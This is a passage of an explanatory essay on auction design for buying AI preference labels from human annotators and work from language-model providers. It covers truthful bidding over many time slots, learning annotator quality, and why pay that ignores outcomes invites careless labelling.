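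Truthfulness also holds only in the long run. If the other bidders don't change their behaviour over time, a bidder's average gain from lying falls to zero, but her total gain may keep growing. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a buyer whose annotators stay for only fifty slots. The proof also requires that the market can move from any state to any other in a single step, whatever the seller does. That condition fails if annotators quit for good or, like Kim, use up their hours.

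### What it means not to lose

Individual rationality has several meanings once pay accumulates. Suppose an annotator completes one batch in each of three slots, and each batch costs her $10. Three buyers each offer her a total of $36, but in different instalments.

| Pay in each slot | Running profit |
|---|---|
| $12, $12, $12 | $2, $4, $6 |
| $16, $8, $12 | $6, $4, $6 |
| $5, $5, $26 | −$5, −$10, $6 |

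All three schedules are individually rational in total, but only the first is individually rational in every slot. Under the second, her running total never falls below zero, but she would rather skip the middle slot. Under the third, she has lost $10 if she leaves, or the project closes, after the second slot.

Feldman and Gonen require continuous individual rationality, which means that a truthful participant's running profit never falls, so she never loses by joining or staying. If the buyer settles up after each slot, this is the same as the per-slot condition. It is stronger when the pay for earlier work can still change, because the buyer may add to that pay but never take any of it back. The annotator in the *OMG* example who stays from slot 1 to slot 5 has this protection. Her pay for one batch, which costs her $2, rises from $2 to $4 and then to $8, so her running profit rises from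 $0 to $2 and then to $6. Leon and Etesami give bidders a much weaker guarantee, that their average profit won't be negative in the very long run.

All of these definitions usually leave out the cost of waiting. A standard auction counts a loser's profit as zero, but she may have spent an hour at her computer hoping for work. If each slot of waiting costs her $1 and each win pays $2 more than the work costs her, she has to win half the slots to break even. If she wins one slot in five, she loses $3, even though each auction was individually rational.

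### Promising everyone some work

People who rarely win tend to leave, which reduces competition among the remaining bidders. Mak and Lam review several schemes to prevent this. One gives losers virtual credits that improve their chances in later auctions, and another guarantees each person a minimum average amount of work. Mak and Lam note that none of the studies of these schemes measured how much the buyer pays to keep people.

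Zhang and colleagues designed an auction that buys data from phone users and guarantees each user a minimum share of wins. They suggest using questionnaires to find out what share would keep people from leaving. The buyer keeps an imaginary queue for each user. If the promised share is one slot in five, the queue grows by 0.2 in every slot and shrinks when the user wins. The buyer weighs the length of the queues against the cost of hiring, so a user with a longer queue is more likely to win. If no queue grows without limit, everyone gets the promised share.

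*Incentivizing and Orchestrating Cloud-Edge LLM Speculative Decoding via Auctions*, by Ji, Jiao and colleagues, applies a similar promise to computing power. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts the next few tokens and a large one checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write every token. The small models run on other people's devices, such as desktop computers and routers, and the owners bid for the work in each slot. The buyer wants to minimise the social cost, which here combines the bids with delays, and each device must win a minimum number of times over the whole period.

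The buyer first assigns prompts to devices so as to keep the longest dispatch delay short. It then chooses winners and draft lengths with primal-dual updates, which alternate between two steps. One step picks the cheapest choice given a penalty for each broken promise. The other adjusts the penalties. For a device promised φ wins in T slots, the penalty λ changes as follows, where x is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and θ sets the speed of adjustment:

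new λ = max(0, λ + θ(φ/T − x))

If a device is promised 60 wins in 300 slots, its penalty rises by 0.2θ with each loss and falls by 0.8θ with each win. A high penalty makes the device look cheaper to the buyer, much as a long queue does.

These steps produce fractions, such as a draft length of 3.4 tokens. Randomised rounding turns this into 4 with 40% probability and 3 with 60% probability, so the average is still 3.4. The payment then follows Myerson's formula, with the probability of winning in place of a definite win or loss. The result should be truthful in expectation, meaning that a true bid gives the highest average profit over the random draws. In Feldman and Gonen's market, truthful reporting is best however the draws turn out, which is a stronger property.

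The payment formula uses the fraction calculated for a device as its chance of winning, but the rounding step hires any device with a positive fraction, as long as it has tokens to draft. Suppose a device bids its true cost of $2, and its fraction is 0.5 for any bid up to $3 and zero above that. The formula pays it 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $1 = $1.50. That would exceed the $1 average cost of a device that worked half the time, but a device that always works would lose 50 cents. In the slot that Ji and colleagues plot, all four winners received more than they bid, so the problem did not show up there.

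The proof that regret grows more slowly than the number of slots also has a gap. It allows for a rounding error in each slot of up to the highest bid multiplied by the number of devices, then treats the sum of these errors as a constant. That sum grows in proportion to the number of slots, so the proof as written does not show that the average shortfall disappears. The matching result for broken promises is safer because rounding only adds winners. But a shortfall in wins that grew like the square root of the number of slots could still reach about 17 after 300 slots, more than the 10 wins promised to some devices in the experiments.

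Across 300 simulated slots of 15 minutes each, the social cost was 30% to 32% lower than with a recent method for choosing draft lengths, 35% to 38% lower than with a method that looks only at the current slot, and 59% to 61% lower than with random choices. The stronger comparison methods differed mainly in how they set the draft length and made their other choices greedily, so the figures don't show how much of the reduction came from the auction.

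### When it pays to lose

Ji and colleagues concede in their introduction that "any rule favoring past losers may distort incentives". They define truthfulness for one auction at a time, as Zhang and colleagues do. *Socially-Optimal Mechanism Design for Incentivized Online Learning*, a 2021 paper that also addresses fairness over time, likewise states that its truthfulness applies "in each slot".

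A small example shows what this leaves out. Hana's cost is $2 a batch and Ivan's is $3. The buyer needs one batch in each of two slots, will pay at most $10 for each, and has promised each of them one win. If both bid truthfully, Hana wins the first slot and receives Ivan's bid of $3, a profit of $1. Only Ivan can win the second slot, so his critical payment is the full $10.

Hana can do better by asking for $4 in the first slot. Ivan then wins that slot and receives $4. Hana is now the only eligible bidder in the second slot, where she receives $10 and makes a profit of $8. Each auction is truthful on its own, because Hana's best bid in either slot would be $2 if the other slot did not exist, but the sequence of two auctions is not truthful.

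Ivan can reason the same way. Both would rather lose the first slot unless it also pays $10, so both have reason to bid the maximum. The buyer then pays $20 instead of $13 for work whose true cost is $5.

The example is extreme because the second slot has only one eligible bidder. If fifty annotators were all owed a win, competition among them would keep the price lower. But queues and penalties create a milder form of the same incentive. If the buyer treats a bid as $3 lower for each unit of queue, and each loss adds 0.2 units, ten losses let an annotator win with a bid $6 higher than before. Her critical payment also rises by $6.

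### Keeping people without rewarding losses

Lowering the maximum price helps only up to a point. Hana gains by waiting whenever the maximum is above $3, and Ivan leaves if it is below $3. To set it at exactly $3, the buyer would have to know Ivan's cost already.

VCG payments over the whole sequence would make both Hana and Ivan truthful, but Ivan would lose money. Hana could do both batches for $4, and giving one to Ivan lowers her cost to $2. He would receive the $2 difference for a batch that costs him $3. The usual proof of individual rationality fails because the promise forces the buyer to hire Ivan even when it would be better off without him.

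Myerson's lemma determines how much the buyer must pay to keep the auction truthful. If Hana and Ivan each win exactly once whatever they bid, their bids can't affect their total pay. That pay must cover any cost up to $10, so the buyer owes each of them $10. The total is $20, the same as when both bid the maximum.

Promises cost the buyer less when they cover only a small part of the work. Over 100 slots with no promises, Hana would win every time at $3, and the buyer would pay $300. Suppose the buyer instead reserves five slots for each of the two bidders, at $10 a slot, and auctions the other 90. It then pays $370, with $100 for the reserved slots and $270 for the rest. Bids don't affect who gets the reserved slots, so neither bidder gains by losing an auction.

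The buyer can also spread the work within each slot. Mak and Lam propose an auction in which the buyer chooses how much extra cost to accept for a more equal division of work. If each batch has 100 comparisons, the buyer could give 95 to the lower bidder and 5 to the higher one. Under Myerson's formula, the buyer pays Hana $3.20 and Ivan $0.50 per slot, which again totals $370 over 100 slots. As long as the division depends only on the current bids, losing in one slot gives a bidder no advantage in later ones.

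The buyer could also pay people to stay. Ivan makes a profit of $35 under either of the last two plans, so paying him and Hana a flat fee of $35 each would leave him just as well off, and the total would again be $370. Hana would do all the work, so the social cost would be $200 instead of $205. This looks like the best of the three plans for a buyer who only wants to keep competition alive, but it attracts people who sign up for the fee and always bid too high to win. A buyer who wants a variety of opinions in its labels also needs Ivan to do some of the labelling.

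None of these plans stops annotators from cooperating. If Hana and Ivan take turns winning while the other bids $10, Hana averages $4 a slot instead of $1, and Ivan averages $3.50 instead of nothing. Each can punish cheating by going back to truthful bids. Because rivals remember and respond, truthful bidding can be the best plan in each slot but not over many slots. Such a deal is much harder to keep up in a large pool of strangers.

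### Auctions for preference labels

No published auction appears to combine bids, many time slots and preference labels. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses VCG payments to get people to reveal their private costs, so that a planner can choose the allocation with the lowest social cost. Participants give feedback about their own costs rather than the quality of an AI model's answers, even though the title mentions preference-based learning.

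*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) deals with preference labels over many slots. In each slot, workers report how likely they think it is that one answer is better than another, and the platform then changes the weight it gives to each worker. To meet the paper's definition of truthfulness, honest reports must bring a worker more influence or pay over all T slots than misreporting would. Hana's auction fails this standard. But the workers in the paper do not bid, so the platform never learns what their time costs.

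## Can the buyer learn who labels well while bidding stays truthful?

An auction that weighs price against quality needs a quality score for each annotator, which the buyer can only learn by hiring annotators and checking their work. We assume for now that quality is a fixed trait, so annotators can't change it by choosing how hard to try, and that the buyer can score every batch it buys.

To learn who labels well, the buyer must still risk wasting slots on untested annotators, because hiring the current favourite reveals nothing about anyone else. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. A buyer who settles on a favourite too early may never rehire a good annotator whose first batch happened to be bad.

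A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. The buyer adds a bonus to each annotator's average score and hires whoever has the highest total. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of batches the annotator has labeled, so if it is 0.3 after four batches, it is 0.06 after a hundred. A newcomer who averages 0.7 over four batches has a total of 1.0, while someone who averages 0.85 over a hundred has 0.91. The newcomer gets the next job, but will keep being hired only if their average is high enough as the bonus shrinks. With a fixed number of annotators, regret over T slots grows roughly as √T.

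### How a bid changes what the buyer learns

That figure assumes truthful bids, but annotators have a new reason to lie when the buyer is learning their quality. Suppose a batch is worth $40 times the annotator's quality. Nora's long record puts her quality at 0.75, and a batch costs her $10. Omar is new, and his quality is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. A batch costs him $12, and one batch will show his quality. The buyer needs one batch in each of two slots. In each slot, it hires whoever offers the larger expected surplus and pays the critical payment for that slot.

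If both bid truthfully, Nora offers a surplus of $20 and Omar offers $18. Nora wins both slots at $12 each and makes a total profit of $4. If she instead asks for $13 in the first slot, Omar wins it and the buyer learns his quality. If his quality is 0.5, his surplus falls to $8, so Nora wins the second slot at $22 and makes $12. If his quality is 1, she makes nothing. Her average profit is $6, so she does better by losing the first slot and letting the buyer test Omar. A bonus for newcomers would change the prices at which losing the first slot is more profitable, but bids could still determine who gets tested.

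Myerson's formula gives a payment that would remove the temptation, but the buyer can't compute it. Suppose each annotator makes one bid for both slots. Nora's payment depends on how much work she would have won with higher bids. If Omar is poor, she would have won the second slot with any bid up to $22, so the buyer owes her $12 + $22 = $34. If he is good, any bid above $12 would have won her nothing, so the buyer owes her $24. Nora won both slots, so Omar never worked and the buyer doesn't know which amount is right.

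### Keeping tests separate from bids

*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) works out what this obstacle means for online advertising. In its model, each advertiser states how much a click is worth to it. The auction shows one ad per round and records only whether users clicked on that ad, but the correct price can depend on the clicks another ad would have received if shown.

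Researchers have proved that a truthful auction must keep its tests separate from its bids. If a round's result can affect whom the auction picks later, the bids can't affect whom it picks in that round. A buyer of labels would therefore test every labeler on a fixed schedule at a fixed rate of pay, then stop updating their scores and use them to run ordinary auctions.

Such a test phase has to be long. With k annotators and M test slots, each annotator does M/k batches, and the error in her score is about √(k/M). The buyer loses up to about M in value during the test phase, and the remaining errors lose about T√(k/M) more over the rest of the project. The total is smallest when M is about k^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and regret is then of the same order. No auction with separate tests can have regret that grows more slowly. Over a million slots, leaving out k and constant factors, regret is 10,000,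 against 1,000 for UCB with truthful bids. UCB does better because the buyer soon stops hiring clearly worse annotators and keeps comparing the close contenders while they do useful work.

Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, found the same growth rate for the auctioneer's lost revenue. They call the extra factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million rounds, the price of truthfulness. Their auction shows every ad for free for a fixed number of rounds, then charges each winner a second price based on the estimated click rates. They also point out that an earlier auction, which Gonen and Pavlov had described as truthful, was not, because the correct prices depended on clicks that the auction never observed.

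These limits depend on strong requirements. Truthful bidding has to be best for every possible sequence of clicks, not just on average. Both papers assume that doubling all the bids doesn't change who wins. Devanur and Kakade prove their limit for two advertisers. For more than two, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins also assume that a change in one advertiser's bid never moves a round from one rival to another.

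A designer can avoid these limits by requiring bidding to be truthful only within each round. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, by Feng, Liaw and Zhou, assumes that advertisers care only about the current round, and brings regret back down to about √T. *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) also requires truthfulness only within each round, and calls fixed test phases impractical. Caring only about the current round is a poor assumption for annotators who stay on a project for weeks. Nora, for example, gained by lying even though both of her auctions were truthful within the slot.

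### Paying by lottery

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, keep truthfulness over the whole series of rounds but make the payments random. Their method also works for sellers. Suppose the maximum price is $30 and Nora bids $10. In 99 cases out of 100, the buyer uses her real bid and pays her $10 for each batch she wins. In the remaining case, it secretly replaces her bid with a random figure between $10 and $30 before the auction starts. She then receives $10 for each batch she wins plus a bonus of $2,000, which is the $20 range divided by the 1% chance. (The full method sometimes raises the figure again, to keep the averages exact.)

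Suppose Nora would win a single auction with any bid up to $20. The random figure is below $20 half the time, so the bonus is worth 1% × ½ × $2,000 = $10 on average. Her average pay is therefore about $20, which is her critical payment. The buyer didn't need to know the $20 threshold, because the method occasionally tests a random bid in place of hers. The same method works for a long series of slots, with one draw per annotator at the start. A truthful annotator never loses money, whatever the draw.

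The learning rule must also be monotone, and ordinary UCB is monotone only on average. Suppose users would click on neither of two ads in the first round but on either in the second. UCB shows the higher bidder's ad first and switches to the other when it gets no click, so the lower bidder gets the only click. The researchers therefore designed a rule that uses results only from rounds scheduled in advance for each ad. With this rule and the lottery, truthful bidding is best for every sequence of clicks, and regret is close to √T.

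The payments make the method hard to use. The proof sets the chance of replacing a bid at 1/T, so over 10,000 slots the buyer would owe $2 billion to an annotator whose bid it had replaced and who still won every slot. Raising the chance to 1 in 100 would keep regret at the same order, but the buyer could still owe $20 million. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that, in the worst case, no general method of this kind can reduce the swings in payment without losing more performance. The method also requires bidders to care only about their average pay, which is hard to expect of a freelancer who needs the money for rent.

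### Freezing the price but not the hiring

Chen and colleagues apply these ideas to a buyer of services. Their main example is a grid operator that pays for electricity reserves or cuts in demand, but the model would also fit labelling if the buyer could score the work. There are n annotators and g kinds of task, such as law or poetry. Each annotator submits one bid that applies to all T slots. In each slot, the buyer sees the kind of task, hires at most one annotator, and observes the value of the batch that annotator labels. Values and costs lie between 0 and 1. Each annotator has a fixed average value for each kind of task, and individual batches vary around it. Regret is the surplus lost compared with a buyer who knows all the average values and costs.

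Their explore-then-commit auction begins with a test phase that ignores the bids and pays 1 for every batch, enough to cover any possible cost. The buyer then freezes the scores. From then on, it hires the annotator with the largest estimated surplus, as long as this is positive, and pays her:

payment = her estimated value − the best rival's estimated surplus (or zero, if that is larger)

The buyer also keeps the payment between 0 and 1. This auction is exactly truthful, no truthful annotator loses money, and regret is about (ng)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With 40 annotators, five subjects and 10,000 slots, the test phase would take about 2,700 slots, more than a quarter of the project, and the buyer would pay the maximum price for each one.

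Chen and colleagues' other auction, frozen-payment UCB, shortens the test phase to about √(ngT) slots, or 1,400 in the same example. The buyer then freezes the scores that set payments but keeps updating a separate set of scores, with UCB bonuses, to decide whom to hire. An annotator's bid can't change what she is paid for a batch, but it can change how often she works and what the buyer learns, so the auction is only approximately truthful.

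The table compares the bounds over a million slots, leaving out n, g and constant factors. The unit is the value of the best possible batch.

| Auction | Test slots | Regret | Possible gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Frozen-payment UCB, short test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Frozen-payment UCB, long test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A gain of 32,000 is only about 0.03 per slot, but it is large next to the regret. The limits on lying also hold only if the best choice for each kind of task is clearly better than the next best. The long test seems to have little use, since explore-then-commit has the same regret and doesn't reward lying. Chen and colleagues prove that no auction with frozen payments can avoid the trade-off. With M test slots, the price is off by about 1/√M, which adds up over the remaining slots to about (T − M)/√M in regret,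 gains from lying, or both.

Frozen payments can also make a truthful annotator lose money. Suppose a batch is again worth $40 times the annotator's quality, and a short test puts Petra's quality at 0.5 when it is really 0.8. If the best rival's surplus is $8, her payment is frozen at $20 − $8 = $12 per batch, but each batch costs her $14. Once the buyer learns that her batches are worth $32, it keeps hiring her, and she loses $2 each time.

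Chen and colleagues simulated three producers and three kinds of task. With truthful bids, frozen-payment UCB had a regret of 370 after 50,000 slots and 528 after a million, while explore-then-commit had 712 and 5,235. The researchers then searched for strategic bids, knowing each simulation's outcomes in advance. These bids raised the regret of frozen-payment UCB from 370 to 805 at 50,000 slots but hardly changed it at 200,000 or more. The short runs are more relevant to labelling, since a $500,000 contract buys only 25,000 batches at $20 each.

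Explore-then-commit could also have done better in this comparison with a shorter test phase. The simulated problem was easy, because the best producer led by at least 0.25 for every kind of task. Testing producers at random added about 0.25 regret per slot, so the test phase of about 20,800 slots accounts for nearly all of the total regret of 5,235. A test phase of 1,000 slots, the length that frozen-payment UCB used, would almost certainly have identified the best producers. Regret would then have been about 250, less than half that of frozen-payment UCB, and the auction would still have been exactly truthful. A buyer can't be sure beforehand that such a short test is enough, but a rough idea from past projects of how much annotators differ may help more than a more sophisticated auction.

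### When the sellers are AI services

Companies that run language models are the sellers in two other designs from 2026. The auction by Rontogiannis and colleagues sets a minimum quality. The platform has to learn each provider's quality, and the providers have to learn their own costs. A provider remains eligible as long as its average score plus a margin of error reaches the minimum. If some eligible providers have served too few queries, the platform picks one of them at random and pays it the maximum price. Otherwise, it chooses the lowest bid after discounting the bids of providers with short records.

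Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that a provider should bid its current estimate of its own average cost if it doesn't know its rivals' costs and qualities or how many queries will follow. This conclusion is weaker than a guarantee that truthful bidding is best however the results turn out. But their setting may be closer to real labelling, because an annotator can't know how long a legal comparison takes until she has done a few.

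*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) removes the test phase by having each provider state its cost and the probability that the buyer will accept its answer. Suppose an accepted answer is worth $40. A provider with a cost of $10 and a 90% chance of acceptance has a score of 0.9 × $40 − $10 = $26. If the runner-up's score is $20, the winner receives $40 − $20 = $20 for an accepted answer and owes the buyer $20 for a rejected one. Its average pay is $16, so its average profit is $6, which equals its lead over the runner-up. A provider that overstated its chances wouldn't raise its pay, but it could win jobs that lose money on average.

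The provider predicts the buyer's verdict, which may differ from the answer's actual quality. The buyer must therefore settle on its method of checking before anyone bids. Errors in the provider's prediction and in the buyer's checking can both reduce the social benefit, and the researchers put a limit on the loss. They suggest that sellers pay into a reserve in advance to cover what they may owe. A company that serves thousands of queries could do this, but few annotators would accept a job in which they lose $20 as well as the time they spent whenever a batch is rejected.

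### A score the annotator can't control

All of these auctions need a quality score that the buyer can observe and the seller can't manipulate. Ad auctions use clicks. Rontogiannis and colleagues recommend their platform for work with reliable checks, such as code with automated tests. Chen and colleagues assume the scores are right on average. They acknowledge that the usefulness of an AI answer may be subjective or only partly checkable, and suggest peer reports as a possible substitute. A preference label comes with no such score, so the buyer has to construct one.

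An imperfect score may still rank annotators well enough if it is wrong by the same amount for everyone. Errors that depend on an annotator's opinions do more harm. Suppose the buyer scores labels by how often they match a reviewer's choices. A careful annotator with unusual tastes might score 0.6 when her work deserves 0.9. If a batch is worth $40 times its quality, she would have to ask for $12 less to compete with an equally careful annotator who shares the reviewer's tastes. The buyer would then learn to hire people who agree with the reviewer, even if everyone bid truthfully.

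### Working hard only during the test

A reliable score doesn't help much if annotators can change their quality after the test. Suppose Quinn can label carefully, with a quality of 0.9 at a cost of $15 a batch, or skim, with a quality of 0.2 at a cost of $3. Careful batches are worth $36, so they produce a surplus of $21, compared with $5 for skimming. The best rival offers a surplus of $15.

Under explore-then-commit, Quinn works carefully during the test, and the buyer then fixes her payment at $36 − $15 = $21. Her later work can't change her score, so she skims, which earns her $18 a batch instead of $6. The buyer pays $21 for work worth $8, and each slot produces $16 less total surplus than careful work would. Regret grows in proportion to T, so the T^(2/3) guarantee no longer holds. A longer test phase would not help, because it would only measure her careful work more precisely.

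Her bid can still be truthful, since stating her cost wins her the job at $21 whether she counts that cost as $15 or $3. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins note that their strong form of truthfulness still holds when click rates change over time. So an auction's bids can stay truthful while the quality of the work falls sharply.

Under frozen-payment UCB, the buyer eventually stops hiring Quinn if she skims, because it keeps scoring her work to decide whom to hire. But her score is an average over her whole record, so it falls slowly. Leaving aside the UCB bonuses, if she has done 100 careful batches and bid $15, she can skim about 28 more before the buyer switches to her rival. If she bid $3, she can skim about 180, at the same $21 each. Giving recent batches more weight would shorten both periods. The buyer could also hide tests among ordinary batches so that Quinn never knew when it was safe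 to skim, but it would need test items that it could score and she couldn't recognise.

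## Why does a truthful bid not secure an honest label?

Quinn started skimming as soon as her work stopped affecting her pay. In an ordinary reverse auction, a winner's work never affects her pay, because the price depends only on the bids.

Let k(e) be what it costs an annotator to label with effort e, and let p be her critical payment. If she wins, her profit is

p − k(e)

Her label doesn't appear in p, so effort can only lower her profit. Her best choice is the cheapest level of effort, which is none. A different auction might change p or her chance of winning, but neither depends on e. The same result therefore holds for a second-price auction, VCG, a lottery or a posted rate, and it holds however little care would cost her. *How Humans Help LLMs* traces moral hazard in annotation to the same source, that annotators who do poor work don't bear its full consequences. (If today's labels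 decide who gets work next month, pay does depend on them, and long working relationships can use this.)

The auction still works as designed. Someone who plans to guess has a true cost of k(0), perhaps ten cents for a couple of clicks, so her best bid is ten cents. No truthful bidder loses money, and the buyer hires the people with the lowest total cost, but the labels it buys are guesses.

This proof covers only monetary incentives. Many annotators would read both answers out of conscience or interest, even at a flat rate. A buyer might get decent labels by relying on these annotators, but an auction makes that harder.

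### Guessers bid less

Suppose 100 people apply for 25 places, each to provide one label. Seventy of them always read carefully, which costs them $2 to $4, and are right 80% of the time. The other thirty always guess, which costs them ten cents, and are right half the time. Everyone truthfully bids their own cost. The 25 lowest bids all come from guessers, as does the lowest losing bid, which sets the price, so the buyer pays $2.50 in total for 25 guesses. If the buyer instead posted a rate of $4 and chose at random among the applicants, 17 or 18 of the 25 would probably be careful, and average accuracy would be about 71%.

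More competition makes the labels in this auction less accurate. With 50 applicants in the same proportions, the winners would be 15 guessers and 10 careful readers, with an average accuracy of 62%. Doubling the pool to 100 lowers the average to 50%. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023) point out in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* that when governments buy goods and services, extra bidders can similarly reduce both the buyer's gain and the total gain if the cheaper suppliers also offer lower quality.

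### When an auction is a poor way to buy

Manelli and Vincent (1992), in the working paper *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, concluded that a buyer who takes the lowest bid typically gets the worst goods when only the sellers know the quality of what they are selling. In the published version, Manelli and Vincent (1995) worked out when an auction is the best method. Often the buyer does better by making suppliers take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time.

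Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, states the condition for essentially the same model. Better goods cost more to supply, so a single number q stands for both a seller's quality and her cost. The buyer values the good at v(q) but can't verify q. F and f describe how costs are spread among sellers, as in Myerson's method. What matters is how this quantity changes with q:

g(q) = v(q) − q − F(q)/f(q)

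If g falls as q rises, a second-price auction with a maximum price is best for the buyer. If g rises throughout, the buyer should choose a seller at random and pay a price that any seller would accept. To maximise the total gain instead, the designer drops the last term.

Selection in a truthful auction must be monotone, so the buyer can't favour the more expensive sellers. The most a truthful rule can do for them is give every seller the same chance of being selected.

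Suppose two annotators apply for one job, and their costs are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. The buyer values the work at $10 plus some amount for each dollar it costs the annotator. The lottery pays $10. The average results are as follows.

| Extra value per dollar of cost | Buyer's gain: auction | Buyer's gain: lottery | Total gain: auction | Total gain: lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
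| $0.50 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $8.33 | $7.50 |
| $1.50 | $8.33 | $7.50 | $11.67 | $12.50 |
| $3.00 | $13.33 | $15.00 | $16.67 | $20.00 |

With these costs, the lottery gives the larger total gain when each extra dollar of cost adds more than $1 of value, and it is better for the buyer when that dollar adds more than $2. Preference labels that nobody can check probably belong in the bottom row, because a label chosen by coin toss is worth nothing and a careful one may be worth far more than the few dollars of reading time it requires. The posted rates on today's labelling platforms resemble Manelli and Vincent's take-it-or-leave-it offers, so they may suit the work better than an auction would.

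Lopomo and colleagues found a compromise for less severe cases, a second-price auction with a floor price. Sellers may not bid below the floor, and if several bid exactly the floor, the buyer picks one at random. In their main example, costs lie between 0 and 1, and quality rises steeply with cost, then more slowly. A floor of 0.75 gives the buyer an average gain of about 0.37, against 0.33 for either an ordinary auction or a lottery. Zhang shows that the buyer may also want to ban bids in the middle of the range. In an example where reliability becomes valuable mainly near the top, sellers must bid either at most 0.346 or exactly 1. The buyer's average gain is 0.448, compared with 0.413 for a second-price auction and 0.394 for random choice.

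Italian public works offer some evidence that this matters in practice. Lopomo and colleagues cite research by Francesco Decarolis on auctions that threw out extreme bids. Firms in these auctions bid so close together that the winner was almost random, yet the resulting contracts tended to have fewer delays and cost overruns than contracts that went to the lowest bidder.

But a floor or a lottery only removes the advantage that guessers have in an auction. If 30 of the 100 applicants guess, about 30% of the winners will still be guessers. Quality is also a fixed trait in these models, whereas the 70 careful annotators could start guessing at any time.

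### Quality that a contract can specify

Buying is much easier when the contract can state the quality and the buyer can verify it. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Auctions with Contract Design*, review the main theory, which the economist Yeon-Koo Che published in 1993. In Che's scoring auctions, each supplier offers a price and a quality, and the buyer ranks the offers by a formula announced in advance.

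Suppose two labelling firms can have either one or two people read each pair of answers. One reading is worth $8 to the buyer, and two are worth $11.50. One reading costs the first firm $3 and two cost it $5. The second firm's costs are $2 and $5.50. An offer's score is its value minus its price. At cost, the first firm's best offer is two readings, which scores $6.50. The second firm's best score is $6, which it can reach with one reading. The first firm wins and receives $5.50, the price at which its score would equal its rival's. Each firm chooses the quality with the largest surplus of value over cost, because that lets it offer the highest score.

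Che also showed that a buyer who cares about its own spending should bias the score to limit efficient suppliers' profits. If the buyer undervalues the second reading by 25 cents, the first firm still wins but receives only $5.25. If the buyer undervalues it by more than 50 cents, the second firm wins, even though the first had the better offer.

A buyer of labels can put some quality requirements in a contract, such as a law degree, a particular native language or a second reader. The buyer can check that two people submitted labels, but not that either of them thought about the answers.

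*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) lets a buyer who needs data to estimate a number test a seller's quality claim after delivery. Suppose one seller asks $2 per sample for data with a variance of 4, and another asks $5 for data with a variance of 2. Each seller's score is price times variance, and the lower score wins. The scores are 8 and 10, so the first seller wins and receives 10 ÷ 4 = $2.50 per sample. The size of the order depends on the runner-up's score, the winner's variance and how much the buyer values accuracy. If the buyer already knows the variances, the winner's bid affects neither her price nor the size of her order, so truthful bidding is best.

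If only the sellers know the variances, they have reason to exaggerate the quality of their data. The buyer therefore runs a lenient statistical test on the delivered data and cancels the contract if the data fail. Hu and colleagues prove that a seller then does nearly as well as possible by slightly understating the quality of her data and adding a small markup to her cost. Both distortions shrink as the order grows.

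Such a test suits measurements, where noise is visible in the data. With preference labels, differences of taste can look just like carelessness. Hu and colleagues also treat quality as fixed and leave it to other researchers to work out how to make sellers put in effort.

### Auctioning a contract instead of a price

Economists began to combine auctions with hidden effort in the 1980s. In *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1987), several firms compete for a project. Each knows something about its future costs when it bids, and the winner can then work to reduce them. The firms bid for a contract with a fixed sum and a rule for sharing any cost overrun. The fixed sum is larger when the winner announces a lower cost or when the second-lowest announced cost is higher. A winner that announces a lower cost also bears a larger share of any overrun.

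Suppose a firm that announces a cost of $100,000 bears 90% of overruns, while one that announces $130,000 bears 60%. If each overspends by $10,000, the first loses $9,000 and the second $6,000, so the first has more reason to control its costs. The buyer accepts weaker effort from the second because a strong incentive at a high announced cost would also attract efficient firms, which could claim high costs and keep the savings.

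McAfee and McMillan (1987) reach a similar result for hired agents in *Competition for Agency Contracts*. The best contract balances choosing the right agent against motivating the agent to work, and in many cases its payment is linear in the outcome. More capable agents keep a larger share of the extra value they produce, so their effort is closer to the ideal level.

Bu and colleagues study effort that comes before the bidding, as when an advertiser designs an ad without knowing whether it will win the slot. The platform rewards the winner in proportion to the quality it later observes. As the number of bidders grows, the best reward approaches the full value of quality to the platform. Bidders who expect a reward will pay more for the slot, so the platform gets back much of the money it spends on rewards.

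Bu and colleagues call auctions in which the buyer pays the bidders "structurally identical". This is only partly true for annotators, because a buyer of labels would recover the reward through lower bids, and bids can't fall below zero if annotators never pay to work.

### A bonus and a deposit

These contracts all tie pay to an outcome that the buyer can observe. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a company that hires annotators likewise needs both a way to check the work and a suitable payment scheme. Suppose the buyer knows the right answer for a label, leaving aside where that answer comes from. An annotator who reads carefully is right 80% of the time, and one who guesses is right 50% of the time. Many annotators bid for one label each, and the pool is so large that no single bid changes the auction price of $3.

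A flat $3 pays the same for reading and guessing. Instead, the buyer can require each winner to hand over $5 in advance, and then pay her $10 if her label is right and nothing if it is wrong. Her average pay is

reading: 0.8 × $10 − $5 = $3

guessing: 0.5 × $10 − $5 = $0

Reading is still worth the auction price, and guessing is now worth nothing. For any price p, if careful readers are right with probability a and guessers with probability g, the same result requires

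bonus = p / (a − g)

deposit = g × p / (a − g)

Bidders still can't gain by misstating their costs. Rosa's cost of reading is $2, so she makes an average of $1 if she wins and reads. Tess's cost is $4. If she bid below that and won, she would lose $1 on average by reading and only break even by guessing, so she has no reason to underbid. In general, winning is worth p − c or zero, whichever is larger, where c is the cost of reading, and a truthful bid already secures that amount.

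Tess neither gains nor loses by guessing. To give her a reason to stay away, the buyer can raise the bonus to $11 and the deposit to $5.80. On average, reading still pays $3, but guessing now loses 30 cents.

### Lying about cost and skipping the work

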